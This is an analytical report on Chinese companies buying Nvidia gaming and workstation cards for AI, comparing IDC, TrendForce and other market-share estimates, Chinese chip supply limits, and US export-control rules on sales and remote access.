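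Gaming cards are hard to cool in a server because manufacturers design most of them for a home computer with one card and plenty of space. Their fans blow much of the hot air back into the case, where the next card would draw it in. Server builders therefore often replace the coolers or leave wide gaps between the cards. Eight cards give off up to 4.6 kilowatts of heat, and they slow down if the server cannot remove it. Even professional cards can have this problem. Schultheis and Alistarh found that four of Nvidia's L40S cards reached only 29% of their theoretical speed on the 32-billion-parameter model, apparently because of their heat or power limits.

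### Nvidia's licence terms

Nvidia also restricts the use of GeForce cards in data centres through its driver licence. The cards need Nvidia's driver software to run AI programs, and since late 2017 the licence has excluded data-centre use, except for blockchain work. A Chinese company that fills a data centre with legally exported gaming cards may therefore be breaking its agreement with Nvidia without breaking US export rules.

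The terms seem to discourage open commercial use more than private use. Luo and colleagues write that the terms keep the RTX 5090 from being widely available for public rental, though Knoop and Holtmann were able to rent theirs through Vast.ai, an online marketplace where owners rent out their machines. Nvidia would find it harder to detect a technology company that ran the cards in its own buildings for its own products.

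The exclusion does not cover the RTX PRO workstation cards, so they are a safer choice for a company that wants to sell computing power openly. Weimob, a Chinese provider of shopping and marketing software, plans to buy about 5,000 RTX PRO 5500s for a computing cluster and lease out the spare capacity, according to The News International's *China's Weimob turns to Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 for AI GPU cluster* (2026).

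## Reconciling the number with Nvidia's falling market share

Nvidia's share of China's AI accelerator market fell from about 62% in the first half of 2025 to 34% a year later, according to IDC. This can be true even if Chinese companies bought a million of Nvidia's gaming and workstation cards. If IDC left those cards out, adding them would raise Nvidia's share to between 41% and 47%, still well below 62%. If IDC had already counted them, Nvidia's data-centre chips alone held less than 34% of the market.

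### IDC's figures

The numbers come from IDC reports that journalists saw. *Chinese AI chips gain huge traction in market* (Ma, 2026) gives a total of more than 1.9 million chips for the first half of 2025. *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (Khaleej Times, 2026), a Reuters story, covers all of 2025. *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強* (劉, 2026) gives the fullest account of the first half of 2026. The figures for the second half of 2025 are the full-year figures minus those for the first half.

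| Period | All AI accelerators | Nvidia | Nvidia's unit share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | About 1.9 million | About 1.2 million | 62% |
| Second half of 2025 (by subtraction) | About 2.1 million | About 1.0 million | About 48% |
| All of 2025 | About 4 million | About 2.2 million | 55% |
| First half of 2026 | 2.008 million | 678,000 | 34% |

Unit share is a seller's share of the number of chips shipped. Nvidia's unit share fell steadily, by about 14 percentage points in each half-year. The market grew by only about 5% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped roughly 530,000 (44%) fewer chips, while its competitors shipped roughly 630,000 more.

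Huawei gained the most, shipping 572,000 chips in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. The next table compares the largest Chinese makers. Figures marked "about" are each maker's share multiplied by the total.

| Maker | Shipped in 2025 | Share in 2025 | Shipped in first half of 2026 | Share in first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% | 572,000 | 28% |
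| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 7% | 133,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3% | About 100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 3% | About 80,000 | 4% |
| Hygon | About 83,000 | 2% | About 60,000 | 3% |

*华为AI芯片中国市场出货量逼近英伟达* (东方财富网, 2026) gives the exact number for T-Head and puts Moore Threads, a Chinese GPU designer, at between 50,000 and 100,000 chips. Nine of the 11 Chinese makers that IDC tracks shipped more chips than in the previous year.

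IDC also splits the market by type of chip. In the first half of 2026, GPU shipments fell 26% to 991,000, while shipments of other accelerators, such as Huawei's Ascend chips, rose nearly 80% to 1.016 million, overtaking GPUs for the first time. This split differs from the one between US and Chinese suppliers because several Chinese companies make GPUs. Excluding Nvidia's chips, GPU shipments rose to about 313,000 from about 130,000 a year before.

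劉 reports that Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon have 95% of the market for non-GPU accelerators, but their shipments in these accounts come to only about 87% of it. IDC may have calculated the 95% differently, for instance by revenue.

For 2026, IDC expects total shipments to grow by 19% and GPU shipments to fall by 9%. That would bring the total to nearly 4.8 million chips, about 2.75 million of them in the second half. Because GPU shipments fell by much more than 9% in the first half, IDC must expect more GPU shipments in the second half of 2026 than in the second half of 2025. The increase could come from Chinese GPUs or Nvidia's.

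### What IDC counts as an AI accelerator

IDC did not say which products make up Nvidia's 34% share, or whether they include advanced chips such as the B200 and B300, according to 凤凰网's *IDC：本土对手崛起 英伟达在华数据中心AI芯片份额降至34%* (2026). People outside IDC therefore can't be sure whether the 678,000 chips include gaming and workstation cards.

IDC's published definitions for its worldwide server survey would cover an RTX card, but only if the card is in the server when the buyer receives it. *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) defines a GPU in a server as "typically a programmable discrete graphics card". If customers buy accelerators directly and install them themselves, IDC treats the server as one without accelerators, according to *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Increased 61% During the Third Quarter of 2025*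 (Seminara and Fernandez, 2025).

A separate 2024 classification by IDC has categories for graphics memory as well as high-bandwidth memory. It also distinguishes between accelerators installed by a factory, a reseller or the end user. These categories would let IDC count graphics cards, though its China report may not use them.

Under the server rules, IDC would count an RTX PRO 5000 that a large server maker such as Inspur installs at the factory, but not an RTX 5090 that a technology company buys from a trader and puts into a server itself. The rules also cover servers that small workshops build from gaming cards, but IDC may not know how many the workshops sell.

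The value of the market implies that many of the Nvidia products in IDC's count were much cheaper than the H20, unless the estimate of that value leaves out part of the market. Ma puts the value at $16 billion for the first half of 2025, or about $8,400 per chip, while an H20 cost around $12,000. If all of Nvidia's 1.2 million chips had been H20s, they would have cost $14.4 billion, leaving $1.6 billion for the other 700,000 chips, or about $2,300 each. That is far too little, because Huawei shipped more than 300,000 of those other chips and earned much more per chip. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) gives Huawei's AI chip revenue for 2025 as $7.5 billion, or about $9,200 for each of its 812,000 chips.

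Figures for the first half of 2026 support the same conclusion. Nvidia officially shipped no new accelerators to Chinese customers in those six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Even after counting the tens of thousands of Hopper chips that Nvidia's accounts allow for in the quarter to July, about 600,000 of IDC's 678,000 are unexplained.

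Some of the GPUs may have been H20s that server makers bought in 2025 and installed later. Others may have been smuggled B200s and B300s, though these are so expensive that they are unlikely to make up most of the total. Graphics cards are the only Nvidia product that Chinese companies reportedly bought in such numbers during this period, and IDC probably counted some of them.

### If IDC left the cards out

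Suppose that Chinese companies bought u thousand gaming and workstation cards for AI in the first half of 2026 and IDC counted none of them. Adding the cards raises both Nvidia's shipments and the size of the market:

Nvidia's unit share = (678 + u) ÷ (2,008 + u)

| Uncounted cards | Nvidia's total | Whole market | Nvidia's unit share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 678,000 | 2,008,000 | 34% |
| 250,000 | 928,000 | 2,258,000 | 41% |
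| 500,000 | 1,178,000 | 2,508,000 | 47% |
| 750,000 | 1,428,000 | 2,758,000 | 52% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,678,000 | 3,008,000 | 56% |

If companies bought the million cards evenly over a year, they would have bought 500,000 in the half-year. The half-year figure could be higher if they bought most of the cards before the reported import ban in May, or lower if they bought many of them in 2025.

Nvidia's share would have fallen in each of these cases. Even if all one million cards were bought in those six months and IDC missed every one, Nvidia would have had 56% of the market, down from 62% a year earlier. It would have needed about 1.5 million uncounted cards to stay at 62%.

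In the row for 500,000 cards, Nvidia's total would have been about 1.18 million, nearly the same as the 1.2 million of a year earlier. Its share would still have fallen by 15 percentage points, because its competitors almost doubled their shipments.

Comparing these adjusted shares with the 2025 figure makes Nvidia look slightly better than it should, because Chinese companies were already using gaming cards for AI then. If IDC had missed 200,000 of them in the first half of 2025, Nvidia's starting share would have been about 66% instead of 62%.

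### If IDC had already counted them

If the 678,000 included 400,000 of the cards, Nvidia's overall share would stay at 34%, but it would have shipped only 278,000 data-centre chips, or 14% of the market as IDC measured it. Excluding the cards from the market total as well would raise that share to 17%.

| Cards in IDC's count | Nvidia's data-centre chips | Share of IDC's total | Share with the cards removed from the total |
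|---|---|---|---|
| None | 678,000 | 34% | 34% |
| 200,000 | 478,000 | 24% | 26% |
| 400,000 | 278,000 | 14% | 17% |
| 500,000 | 178,000 | 9% | 12% |

IDC could also have counted some of the cards and missed the rest, which seems the most likely outcome given how its server rules treat cards that the buyer installs. Suppose that companies bought 500,000 cards in the half-year, and that IDC counted 200,000 in finished servers and missed the other 300,000. Nvidia would have 42% of a market that includes all the cards, but 26% of the market for data-centre chips. The split between counted and missed cards is only an illustration.

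### TrendForce's forecast of nearly 90%

The Taiwanese research firm TrendForce estimates a much smaller market share for foreign suppliers than IDC does. Its *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), published in August, projects that domestic products will take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market that year.

The firm had raised that forecast over the year. In December 2025, TrendForce (2025) expected imports such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325 to have nearly 30% of the high-end market. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that by June the firm had lowered its figure for foreign suppliers to 21%, though that figure was for the AI server market. In August, the firm still considered H200 deliveries highly uncertain.

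Both imports TrendForce named in December are data-centre chips, so its high-end category probably excludes gaming and workstation cards. If IDC counts such cards, removing them should bring the two firms' figures closer together. IDC's unadjusted figures give suppliers other than Nvidia 66% of the market in the first half of 2026. Removing 400,000 such cards raises that share to 83%, and removing 500,000 raises it to 88%. These percentages include AMD, which had 4% of IDC's market in 2025, so the Chinese share would be a few points lower.

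The figures for 2025 also suggest that IDC and TrendForce count different products. IDC gives Nvidia and AMD a combined 59% of that year's market, while TrendForce gives all foreign suppliers 34%. If both firms counted chips and agreed that Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million, TrendForce's 34% would mean 850,000 foreign chips, about 1.5 million fewer than IDC counted. If TrendForce also left out some Chinese chips, the gap in foreign chips would be even larger.

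Graphics cards may explain only part of this difference. A high-end category can also exclude less powerful Chinese chips. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese suppliers will ship 2.123 million "high-end cloud AI accelerators" in 2026, up 136% from 2025. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, little more than half of IDC's number. TrendForce may also measure servers or revenue instead of chips. It forecasts that chips Chinese internet companies design for themselves will have 23% of the AI server market in 2026, whereas T-Head and Kunlunxin together have only 11% in IDC's count. TrendForce's forecast also covers a whole year, while IDC reports shipments for the first six months.

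The table includes two further estimates, from the investment banks Bernstein and Morgan Stanley.

| Firm | What the share describes | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | Nvidia's share of AI accelerators shipped | 55% | 34% in the first half |
| Bernstein | Nvidia's share of AI accelerators | 40% | 8% |
| TrendForce, June | Chinese share of AI servers | 66% | 79% |
| TrendForce, August | Chinese share of high-end AI chips | Not given | Nearly 90% |
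| Morgan Stanley | China's self-sufficiency in AI chips | 35% | 45% |

Morgan Stanley's estimate for 2026 is half of TrendForce's, but it dates from October. 东方财富网, which reported the estimate, does not explain how the bank defines self-sufficiency. The bank may be comparing Chinese production with everything Chinese companies need, including chips they use abroad. It expects the self-sufficiency rate to reach 68% in 2027 and forecasts Chinese shipments of 4.8 million chips that year.

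Combining market-share figures from different firms is not a reliable way to describe a trend. A table in Tom's Hardware's August article on TrendForce's forecast credits TrendForce with a 55% share for Nvidia in 2025, but the numbers match IDC's. Someone who trusted the label would conclude that TrendForce expected Nvidia's share to fall from 55% to less than 10% in a year. TrendForce itself puts the foreign share for 2025 at only 34%.

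### What Nvidia and Huawei have said

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has given both the highest and the lowest figures for the company's share of the Chinese market. He told the Associated Press that Nvidia held roughly 95% before the export controls, according to MarketScale's *Nvidia's China AI chip share is forecast to collapse*. In May 2026, he put the share at "zero", according to Tom's Hardware.

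Zero is a fair description of Nvidia's authorised sales of data-centre chips at that time, since no Chinese company had yet received an H200 under the new licences. But Chinese companies were also installing Nvidia products that those sales don't include, so Huang's "zero" and IDC's 34% can both be right if IDC counted mostly graphics cards, older stock and smuggled chips. Huang also has a reason to choose the narrower measure. He has argued against the export controls by saying that they force Nvidia to hand a $50 billion market to Huawei, and a share of zero supports that argument better than a share of 34%.

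Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, was more careful. According to 东方财富网, he said in mid-September that Nvidia's share in China was hard to count, but that Huawei's Ascend chips had probably overtaken Nvidia's in the data Huawei could collect. Huawei benefits from this claim, and IDC's figures instead put Nvidia ahead by 106,000 chips in the first half of the year. If more than 106,000 of Nvidia's 678,000 chips were graphics cards, Huawei shipped more data-centre chips than Nvidia, and Xu was right about that part of the market.

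### Chips, revenue and computing capacity

A unit share counts a $2,300 gaming card and a $12,000 data-centre chip equally. A revenue share weights each product by its price, and a capacity share weights it by its computing power. The three can move in different directions. For example, Stolarski and colleagues report that in IDC's worldwide server figures for the second quarter of 2026, shipments of servers with GPUs fell 10.8% from a year earlier, but revenue grew 28.1% because the average price rose 43.6%.

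Nvidia's shift towards graphics cards in China would reduce its revenue. The table shows the effect of replacing 500,000 H20s, at $12,000 each, with the same number of RTX 5090 D V2s, at $2,300 each.

| | 500,000 H20s | 500,000 RTX 5090 D V2s | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 500,000 | 500,000 | None |
| Price paid by buyers | $6.0 billion | $1.15 billion | −81% |
| Combined memory bandwidth | 2.0 billion GB/s | 0.67 billion GB/s | −66% |
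| Combined total processing performance | 1.2 billion | 2.4 billion | +101% |

Nvidia's unit share would not change, but its revenue would fall by four-fifths. Its share of computing capacity would fall if measured by bandwidth but rise if measured by arithmetic speed. Even so, a million of the cards do the inference work of only 200,000 to 300,000 H200s.

A comparison with Huawei also depends on whether it counts chips or revenue. At the 2025 average of about $9,200 per chip, Huawei's 572,000 chips in the first half of 2026 would have brought in about $5.3 billion. Half a million gaming cards would equal 87% of Huawei's shipments but would have cost buyers only $1.15 billion, or 22% as much. Yet an RTX 5090 D V2 has roughly the same memory bandwidth as Huawei's new Ascend 950PR, so revenue alone would understate the cards' importance to a company that needs to run small models.

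In a Bloomberg survey, executives at Chinese companies said domestic chips took 30% of their AI accelerator budgets, and they expected this to rise to 46% over the next 12 months, according to TrendForce's *Chinese Firms Reportedly Raise Domestic AI Chip Budget Share*. IDC counted units rather than spending, and domestic chips had a higher share in its count, at 41% in 2025 and probably about 62% in the first half of 2026.

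If Nvidia's products in China were mostly cheap gaming cards, its share of spending should be lower than its share of units, not higher. The survey is therefore some evidence that companies were still paying for expensive Nvidia chips as well. But their budgets may include chips for data centres abroad, which IDC would not count as shipments to China. A survey of executives can also give a small company as much weight as ByteDance.

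## Judging what the purchases say about China's dependence on US chips

Chinese companies may have bought a million Nvidia cards because they cannot do without Nvidia, or because they needed chips until Chinese chipmakers could supply enough. The industry insiders behind the Financial Times report take the first view, according to Tom's Hardware. The plans of the Chinese government and some of the buyers fit the second explanation better.

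The purchases alone cannot show how much China depends on US chips, because a company that is short of chips will buy Nvidia cards whether or not it wants to switch to Chinese ones later.

### Why Chinese chipmakers fell short

The same report says China's production of AI chips doubled in 2026 but still could not meet demand from the country's largest technology companies. The doubling is believable because, according to IDC, Nvidia's competitors, most of them Chinese, almost doubled their shipments in the first half of the year.

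If Chinese output doubled from about 1.65 million chips in 2025, it would reach 3.3 million. An RTX 5090 D V2 gaming card has about the same memory bandwidth as Huawei's new Ascend 950PR, so replacing a million of the cards would take roughly another million Chinese chips of that kind. Output would then have had to reach about 4.3 million, or 2.6 times its 2025 level. The shortfall was larger than this because companies were also ordering millions of RTX PRO 5500s.

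Part of the problem is manufacturing. Export controls prevent SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. SMIC can make fairly advanced chips on older machines by printing the finest layers in several passes, but each extra pass takes machine time and adds another chance of a defect. 권 also blames limited access to chipmaking equipment for Chinese firms' difficulty in catching up with US companies.

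A chip factory can raise its output a great deal by reducing defects, without buying new machines. A standard silicon wafer has room for about 75 chips of 700 square millimetres, a typical size for a large AI accelerator. If, for example, half of the chips work, 3.3 million accelerators need about 88,000 wafers, compared with about 147,000 if only 30% work. Some accelerators, including Huawei's Ascend 910C, join two large chips and need twice as many wafers.

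Chinese designers can also look for a manufacturer abroad, but this is getting harder. US rules presume that an advanced chip from a designer without US approval is a controlled AI chip unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), manufacturers have had fewer ways to overcome that presumption since November, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. The change came too late to explain the 2026 shortage but could prolong it.

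Memory is the other physical limit. Gao (2026), in *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia's advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers*, reports a forecast by the research group Bloomberg Intelligence that a global memory shortage would limit the growth of Chinese firms such as SMIC. The group thought the main difficulty was shifting from computing power to the supply of high-bandwidth memory, and expected the Chinese memory maker ChangXin to benefit.

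The newest Chinese chips have the same weakness on paper. Huawei's Atlas 350 accelerator, which uses the Ascend 950PR, is supposed to have almost three times the computing performance of Nvidia's H20, according to Tom's Hardware. But its reported memory bandwidth is about a third of the H20's, so it should process long prompts faster than an H20 but generate answers more slowly. T-Head's Zhenwu 810E has less than a fifth of the H20's bandwidth. Nvidia's graphics cards use ordinary graphics memory, so Nvidia can make more of them without needing more high-bandwidth memory.

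Supply problems may also explain the gap between Cambricon's sales expectations and its shipments. The company expected to sell more than 500,000 of its Siyuan 590 accelerators, though Tom's Hardware doesn't say over what period. IDC's figures imply that it shipped only about 100,000 accelerators of all kinds in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware also questions whether Cambricon can get the materials for its next model.

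The third cause is software. Companies have to adapt programs written for CUDA before running them on Chinese chips. Kunlunxin offers software that translates CUDA code, and its parent company, Baidu, has tuned its AI programming tools for Kunlunxin's chips. Huawei has a separate platform called CANN. A company that buys from several Chinese makers may therefore have to maintain several versions of the same program.

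Manufacturing and memory look like the main causes of the shortage of Chinese chips for inference. Software can explain why a company prefers Nvidia, but if Nvidia's CUDA software were the main obstacle, Chinese makers would have had unsold chips. Instead, nine of the 11 makers that IDC tracks shipped more than the year before. Government pressure to buy domestic chips probably helped, so rising shipments don't prove that customers liked them. Software probably matters more for training, where the government had to withdraw its demand that firms use domestic chips.

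### What Beijing and the buyers plan

Gao reports that China is allocating about 2 trillion yuan ($294 billion) to data centres over five years. Under the plan, domestic companies are to supply at least 80% of core technologies such as chips.

China could meet that target and still buy a million Nvidia gaming cards every year. Suppose that half of the money goes to chips, or about $29 billion a year, and that the 80% refers to spending. Chinese makers would receive $23.5 billion, enough for about 2.6 million chips a year at Huawei's average 2025 price of $9,200. The remaining $5.9 billion could go to foreign suppliers, and a million RTX 5090 D V2s would cost $2.3 billion at the launch price.

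The plan may also have limited influence over the largest buyers, because it is led by the government, while ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent build data centres with their own money. Their $35 billion of RTX PRO 5500 orders alone exceed what the plan would spend on chips in a year under the same assumption.

Chinese companies could spend as much on foreign chips as before even while shifting their budgets toward domestic ones. In a Bloomberg Intelligence survey published in July 2026, often cited as evidence of a shift away from Nvidia, 60 Chinese executives expected domestic products to rise from 30% to 46% of their AI accelerator budgets. Foreign products would still get 54%, down from 70%, and spending on them would not fall if the budgets grew by 30%. Growth on that scale is quite possible, since 80% of the executives said their infrastructure spending was already over budget, mostly because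 of AI.

The executives surveyed worked for software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies, so their answers may not describe the internet companies that buy the most chips. The survey had only 60 respondents, so the averages could also be wrong by several percentage points. It is reasonable evidence that ordinary companies want to buy more Chinese chips, but it doesn't show that they can get them.

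The large buyers are also turning to Chinese suppliers. Deng reported in June that the biggest internet companies were rapidly expanding their use of processors from Huawei and Cambricon. TrendForce, citing Reuters, reported that ByteDance was in talks to buy inference chips from the Chinese designer Iluvatar CoreX and was evaluating Kunlunxin's processors. Talks and evaluations are weaker evidence than purchases, and a company may use them to get a better price elsewhere.

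ByteDance was also one of the companies that the US government approved to buy H200s, and it ordered RTX PRO 5500s in the same year. It seems to be buying from everyone who can supply it, as a company would in a shortage, so it is hard to infer from any one of these deals which supplier it prefers.

The RTX 6000D workstation card shows the effect of scarcity more clearly. Chinese companies avoided it in 2025, but its price in China has since doubled, according to 권. The card had not improved, so buyers probably became less choosy because computing power was scarcer. That supports the idea that they buy Nvidia's weaker cards out of need. It also means Chinese chipmakers had a year to fill the gap and could not.

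### What each side infers in Washington

Nvidia argues that the limits on its sales harm the United States. When Reuters reported the RTX PRO 5500 orders in October, Nvidia blamed "outdated" curbs, according to the headline of Stan's account. Nvidia could cite the million cards as evidence that Chinese companies still want its products and would buy better ones if allowed. But a million gaming cards would cost less than 5% of the $50 billion market that Huang says the controls give Huawei, so the purchases do not show that Nvidia has kept that market.

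Chinese experts make a similar argument in Global Times' *Washington uses Nvidia’s Huang as political leverage to expand tech restrictions* (2026), warning that tougher restrictions would speed up China's development of its own alternatives. Global Times is a state-run newspaper, and both Nvidia and the Chinese government would benefit from looser US limits.

Supporters of tighter limits are more concerned with what China could do with the computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) argues that advanced computing power can train and run models that help an adversary develop weapons, spy on computer networks and spread disinformation. On this view, the purchase of a million cards shows that the limits work only in part. Companies that would have preferred B300s had to settle for gaming cards, but they still gained as much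 inference capacity as 200,000 to 300,000 H200s would provide.

Political support for tighter limits grew in November after a scandal at Nvidia. Huang stepped down after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China, according to AsiaOne's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On 12 November the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said consensus was growing in Congress to limit chip exports to China. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi wanted Congress to act before the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *US lawmaker seeks tighter chip export controls over Nvidia concerns* (2026).

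Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, told CNN on 29 November that the government would tighten controls if advanced chips had reached China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026). He added that sales of the next generation of chips would also face stricter procedures.

Huang was chief executive again by 1 December, when members of the House questioned him in private for nearly 12 hours about his conduct and Nvidia's export practices. Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026) reports that lawmakers also raised concerns about chip shipments after Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, testified. This scrutiny mainly concerns restricted chips that may have reached China illegally, so it has little direct bearing on gaming cards that Nvidia sold legally.

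The disagreement depends on what Chinese companies would do without Nvidia's cards. If manufacturing and memory limit how many chips China can make, a US ban on the cards would not produce many more Huawei chips in the following year. The main effect would be to leave Chinese companies with less computing power, as supporters of tighter limits intend. The shortage of Chinese chips also weakens Nvidia's claim that selling to China holds Huawei back, because Nvidia's cards take few sales from Huawei if it can sell every chip it makes.

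Over several years, Nvidia's argument becomes stronger. Without competition from Nvidia, Chinese chipmakers could charge more and invest the money in new factories, and developers would have more reason to move their programs away from CUDA. How quickly this would happen depends largely on whether China can get or build better chipmaking equipment, and money alone may not be enough for that.

### Moves to restrict the cards since October

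No official US measure announced between October and early December 2026 appears to single out gaming or workstation cards that were already within the limits. Congress could still cover them in new legislation. The Information's *Nvidia’s Next Headache* reports that in late October White House officials gave congressional staff feedback on export controls that might go into an annual package of policy legislation.

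The main change was the bureau's November rule on remote access to AI chips. It covers chips in entry 3A090 of the export control list, such as the RTX 5090, and computers that contain them. The RTX 5090 D V2 and the RTX PRO 5000 are not in that entry, so the rule should not affect their sale to China.

The United States could control these cards by ending the exemption for chips that are not meant for data centres. The RTX 5090 D V2 would then need a licence, but so would less powerful cards such as the RTX 5080, which many people buy only to play games. Nvidia would lose sales to gamers in China as well as to AI companies.

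The government was divided over how far to go even on the most advanced chips. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, cite sources who said that Trump had approved action three times while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick held it up. The announcement of the November rule is consistent with that account. The bureau belongs to Lutnick's department, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing and directing it. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's official term for AI under an executive order.)

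### Renting Nvidia chips abroad

Chinese companies can also get Nvidia computing power by renting it in another country. A company in Beijing can send its data to a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and get the results back without importing a chip. It can use chips such as the B300 that the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. These have the fast links that large training runs need, so rented capacity is much better than gaming cards for building a leading model.

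Renting also has disadvantages, because the company depends on a foreign provider and may have to send sensitive data abroad. A government can cut off access to rented chips even after they are installed, but would find it much harder to take back gaming cards already in China.

Some Chinese companies may have bought restricted chips outright through foreign subsidiaries. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US officials feared this in June and that the government issued guidance to close the loophole. Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the B300.

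In November companies hurried to secure rented capacity before the rules changed. On 12 November The Business Times, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that a large Chinese cloud provider had discussed reserving capacity abroad and that other companies had contacted data centre operators. It also reported that smaller AI developers were considering similar steps, including approaching suppliers in South-East Asia. The sources described discussions and enquiries rather than signed contracts, so it is unclear how much capacity the companies secured.

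A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The department filed the rule only three days earlier, on 16 November, which some reports give as its start date. Centres that already provided such computing power have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

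Morrison Foerster puts the licensing threshold at a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so Chinese customers could use about 758 of them in one data centre without a licence. The threshold also applies to a group of data centres that share work over a network, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting one cluster between two buildings.

That is still a useful amount of computing power. A cluster of 758 H200s running at a fifth of its top 8-bit speed could train a model like DeepSeek V3 in about four months. But matching the inference capacity of a million gaming cards would take 200,000 to 300,000 H200s, or 260 to 400 separate data centres just below the threshold. Renting abroad without licences therefore cannot easily replace purchases on the scale the Financial Times reported.

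The rule has other provisions that matter to Chinese companies:

- Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. They do not need one if the chips are for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States, provided that the supplier meets reporting requirements.
- The bureau will review applications to serve Chinese customers case by case, so it could still approve some.
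- Commercial recommender systems, which choose videos or products to show to users, are exempt from the limits on remote access.

The exemption could let ByteDance and Alibaba keep running recommendation systems on rented chips abroad and use more of their chips at home for other AI work.

Data centre operators may be more cautious than the rule requires. Morales's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (2026) reports that Nvidia warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted alone, though it is unclear what they would be.

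Demand for rented chips is better evidence of reliance on Nvidia for training than the million cards are. Until November, companies could rent Nvidia's best products abroad without the import bans and export limits that distort their choices at home, and many did. But they may have had few Chinese chips to choose from there, so their rentals aren't a fair test of which chips they prefer. Figures for chip shipments to China leave out this rented capacity, so they understate how much Chinese companies use Nvidia.

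### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The best evidence would come from a period when companies could buy either Nvidia or Chinese chips promptly, at similar prices for the same performance and without government pressure. The table lists what to expect then, and some signs that could appear sooner.

| What to look for | If companies rely on Nvidia | If the cards are a stopgap |
|---|---|---|
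| Purchases when both kinds of chip are available | Companies keep buying Nvidia cards | Companies buy Chinese chips for most new inference work |
| Prices of Nvidia cards in China as domestic output grows | They stay well above launch prices | They fall, allowing for price changes elsewhere |
| Stocks of Chinese accelerators | Makers have unsold chips while Nvidia cards are scarce | Makers sell almost everything they produce |
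| Software for new Chinese models | Developers support CUDA first and Chinese chips later | Developers support Chinese chips from the start |

Past episodes are poor tests of China's dependence on US chips because governments interfered with most of them. Beijing urged companies not to use the H20 and restricted purchases of the H200, so weak sales of those chips are limited evidence of what buyers wanted. Companies turned down the RTX 6000D partly because they hoped for a better Nvidia product, so their refusal is hardly a sign that they preferred Huawei.

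Smuggled RTX 5090s are more informative. A buyer who pays over three times the launch price and takes a legal risk must have a strong reason to want the card. The reason could be that the buyer needs CUDA, but it could also be that a Chinese accelerator would have taken months to arrive.

The evidence so far suggests that China's dependence on US chips differs between training and inference. Companies still rely on Nvidia to train their most advanced models, and early tests with linked desktop chips do not change that. For inference, the cards look more like a stopgap, because Chinese makers are selling many more chips and their output seems to be limited mainly by manufacturing and memory. If those limits persist, companies could still need the cards for years.

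The RTX PRO 5500 should provide a better test when deliveries begin in 2027, by showing whether Chinese companies still pay the full $11,400 for every card Nvidia can deliver once Huawei and others have more chips to sell. Cancelled orders would not show much, since many of the orders are probably duplicates.
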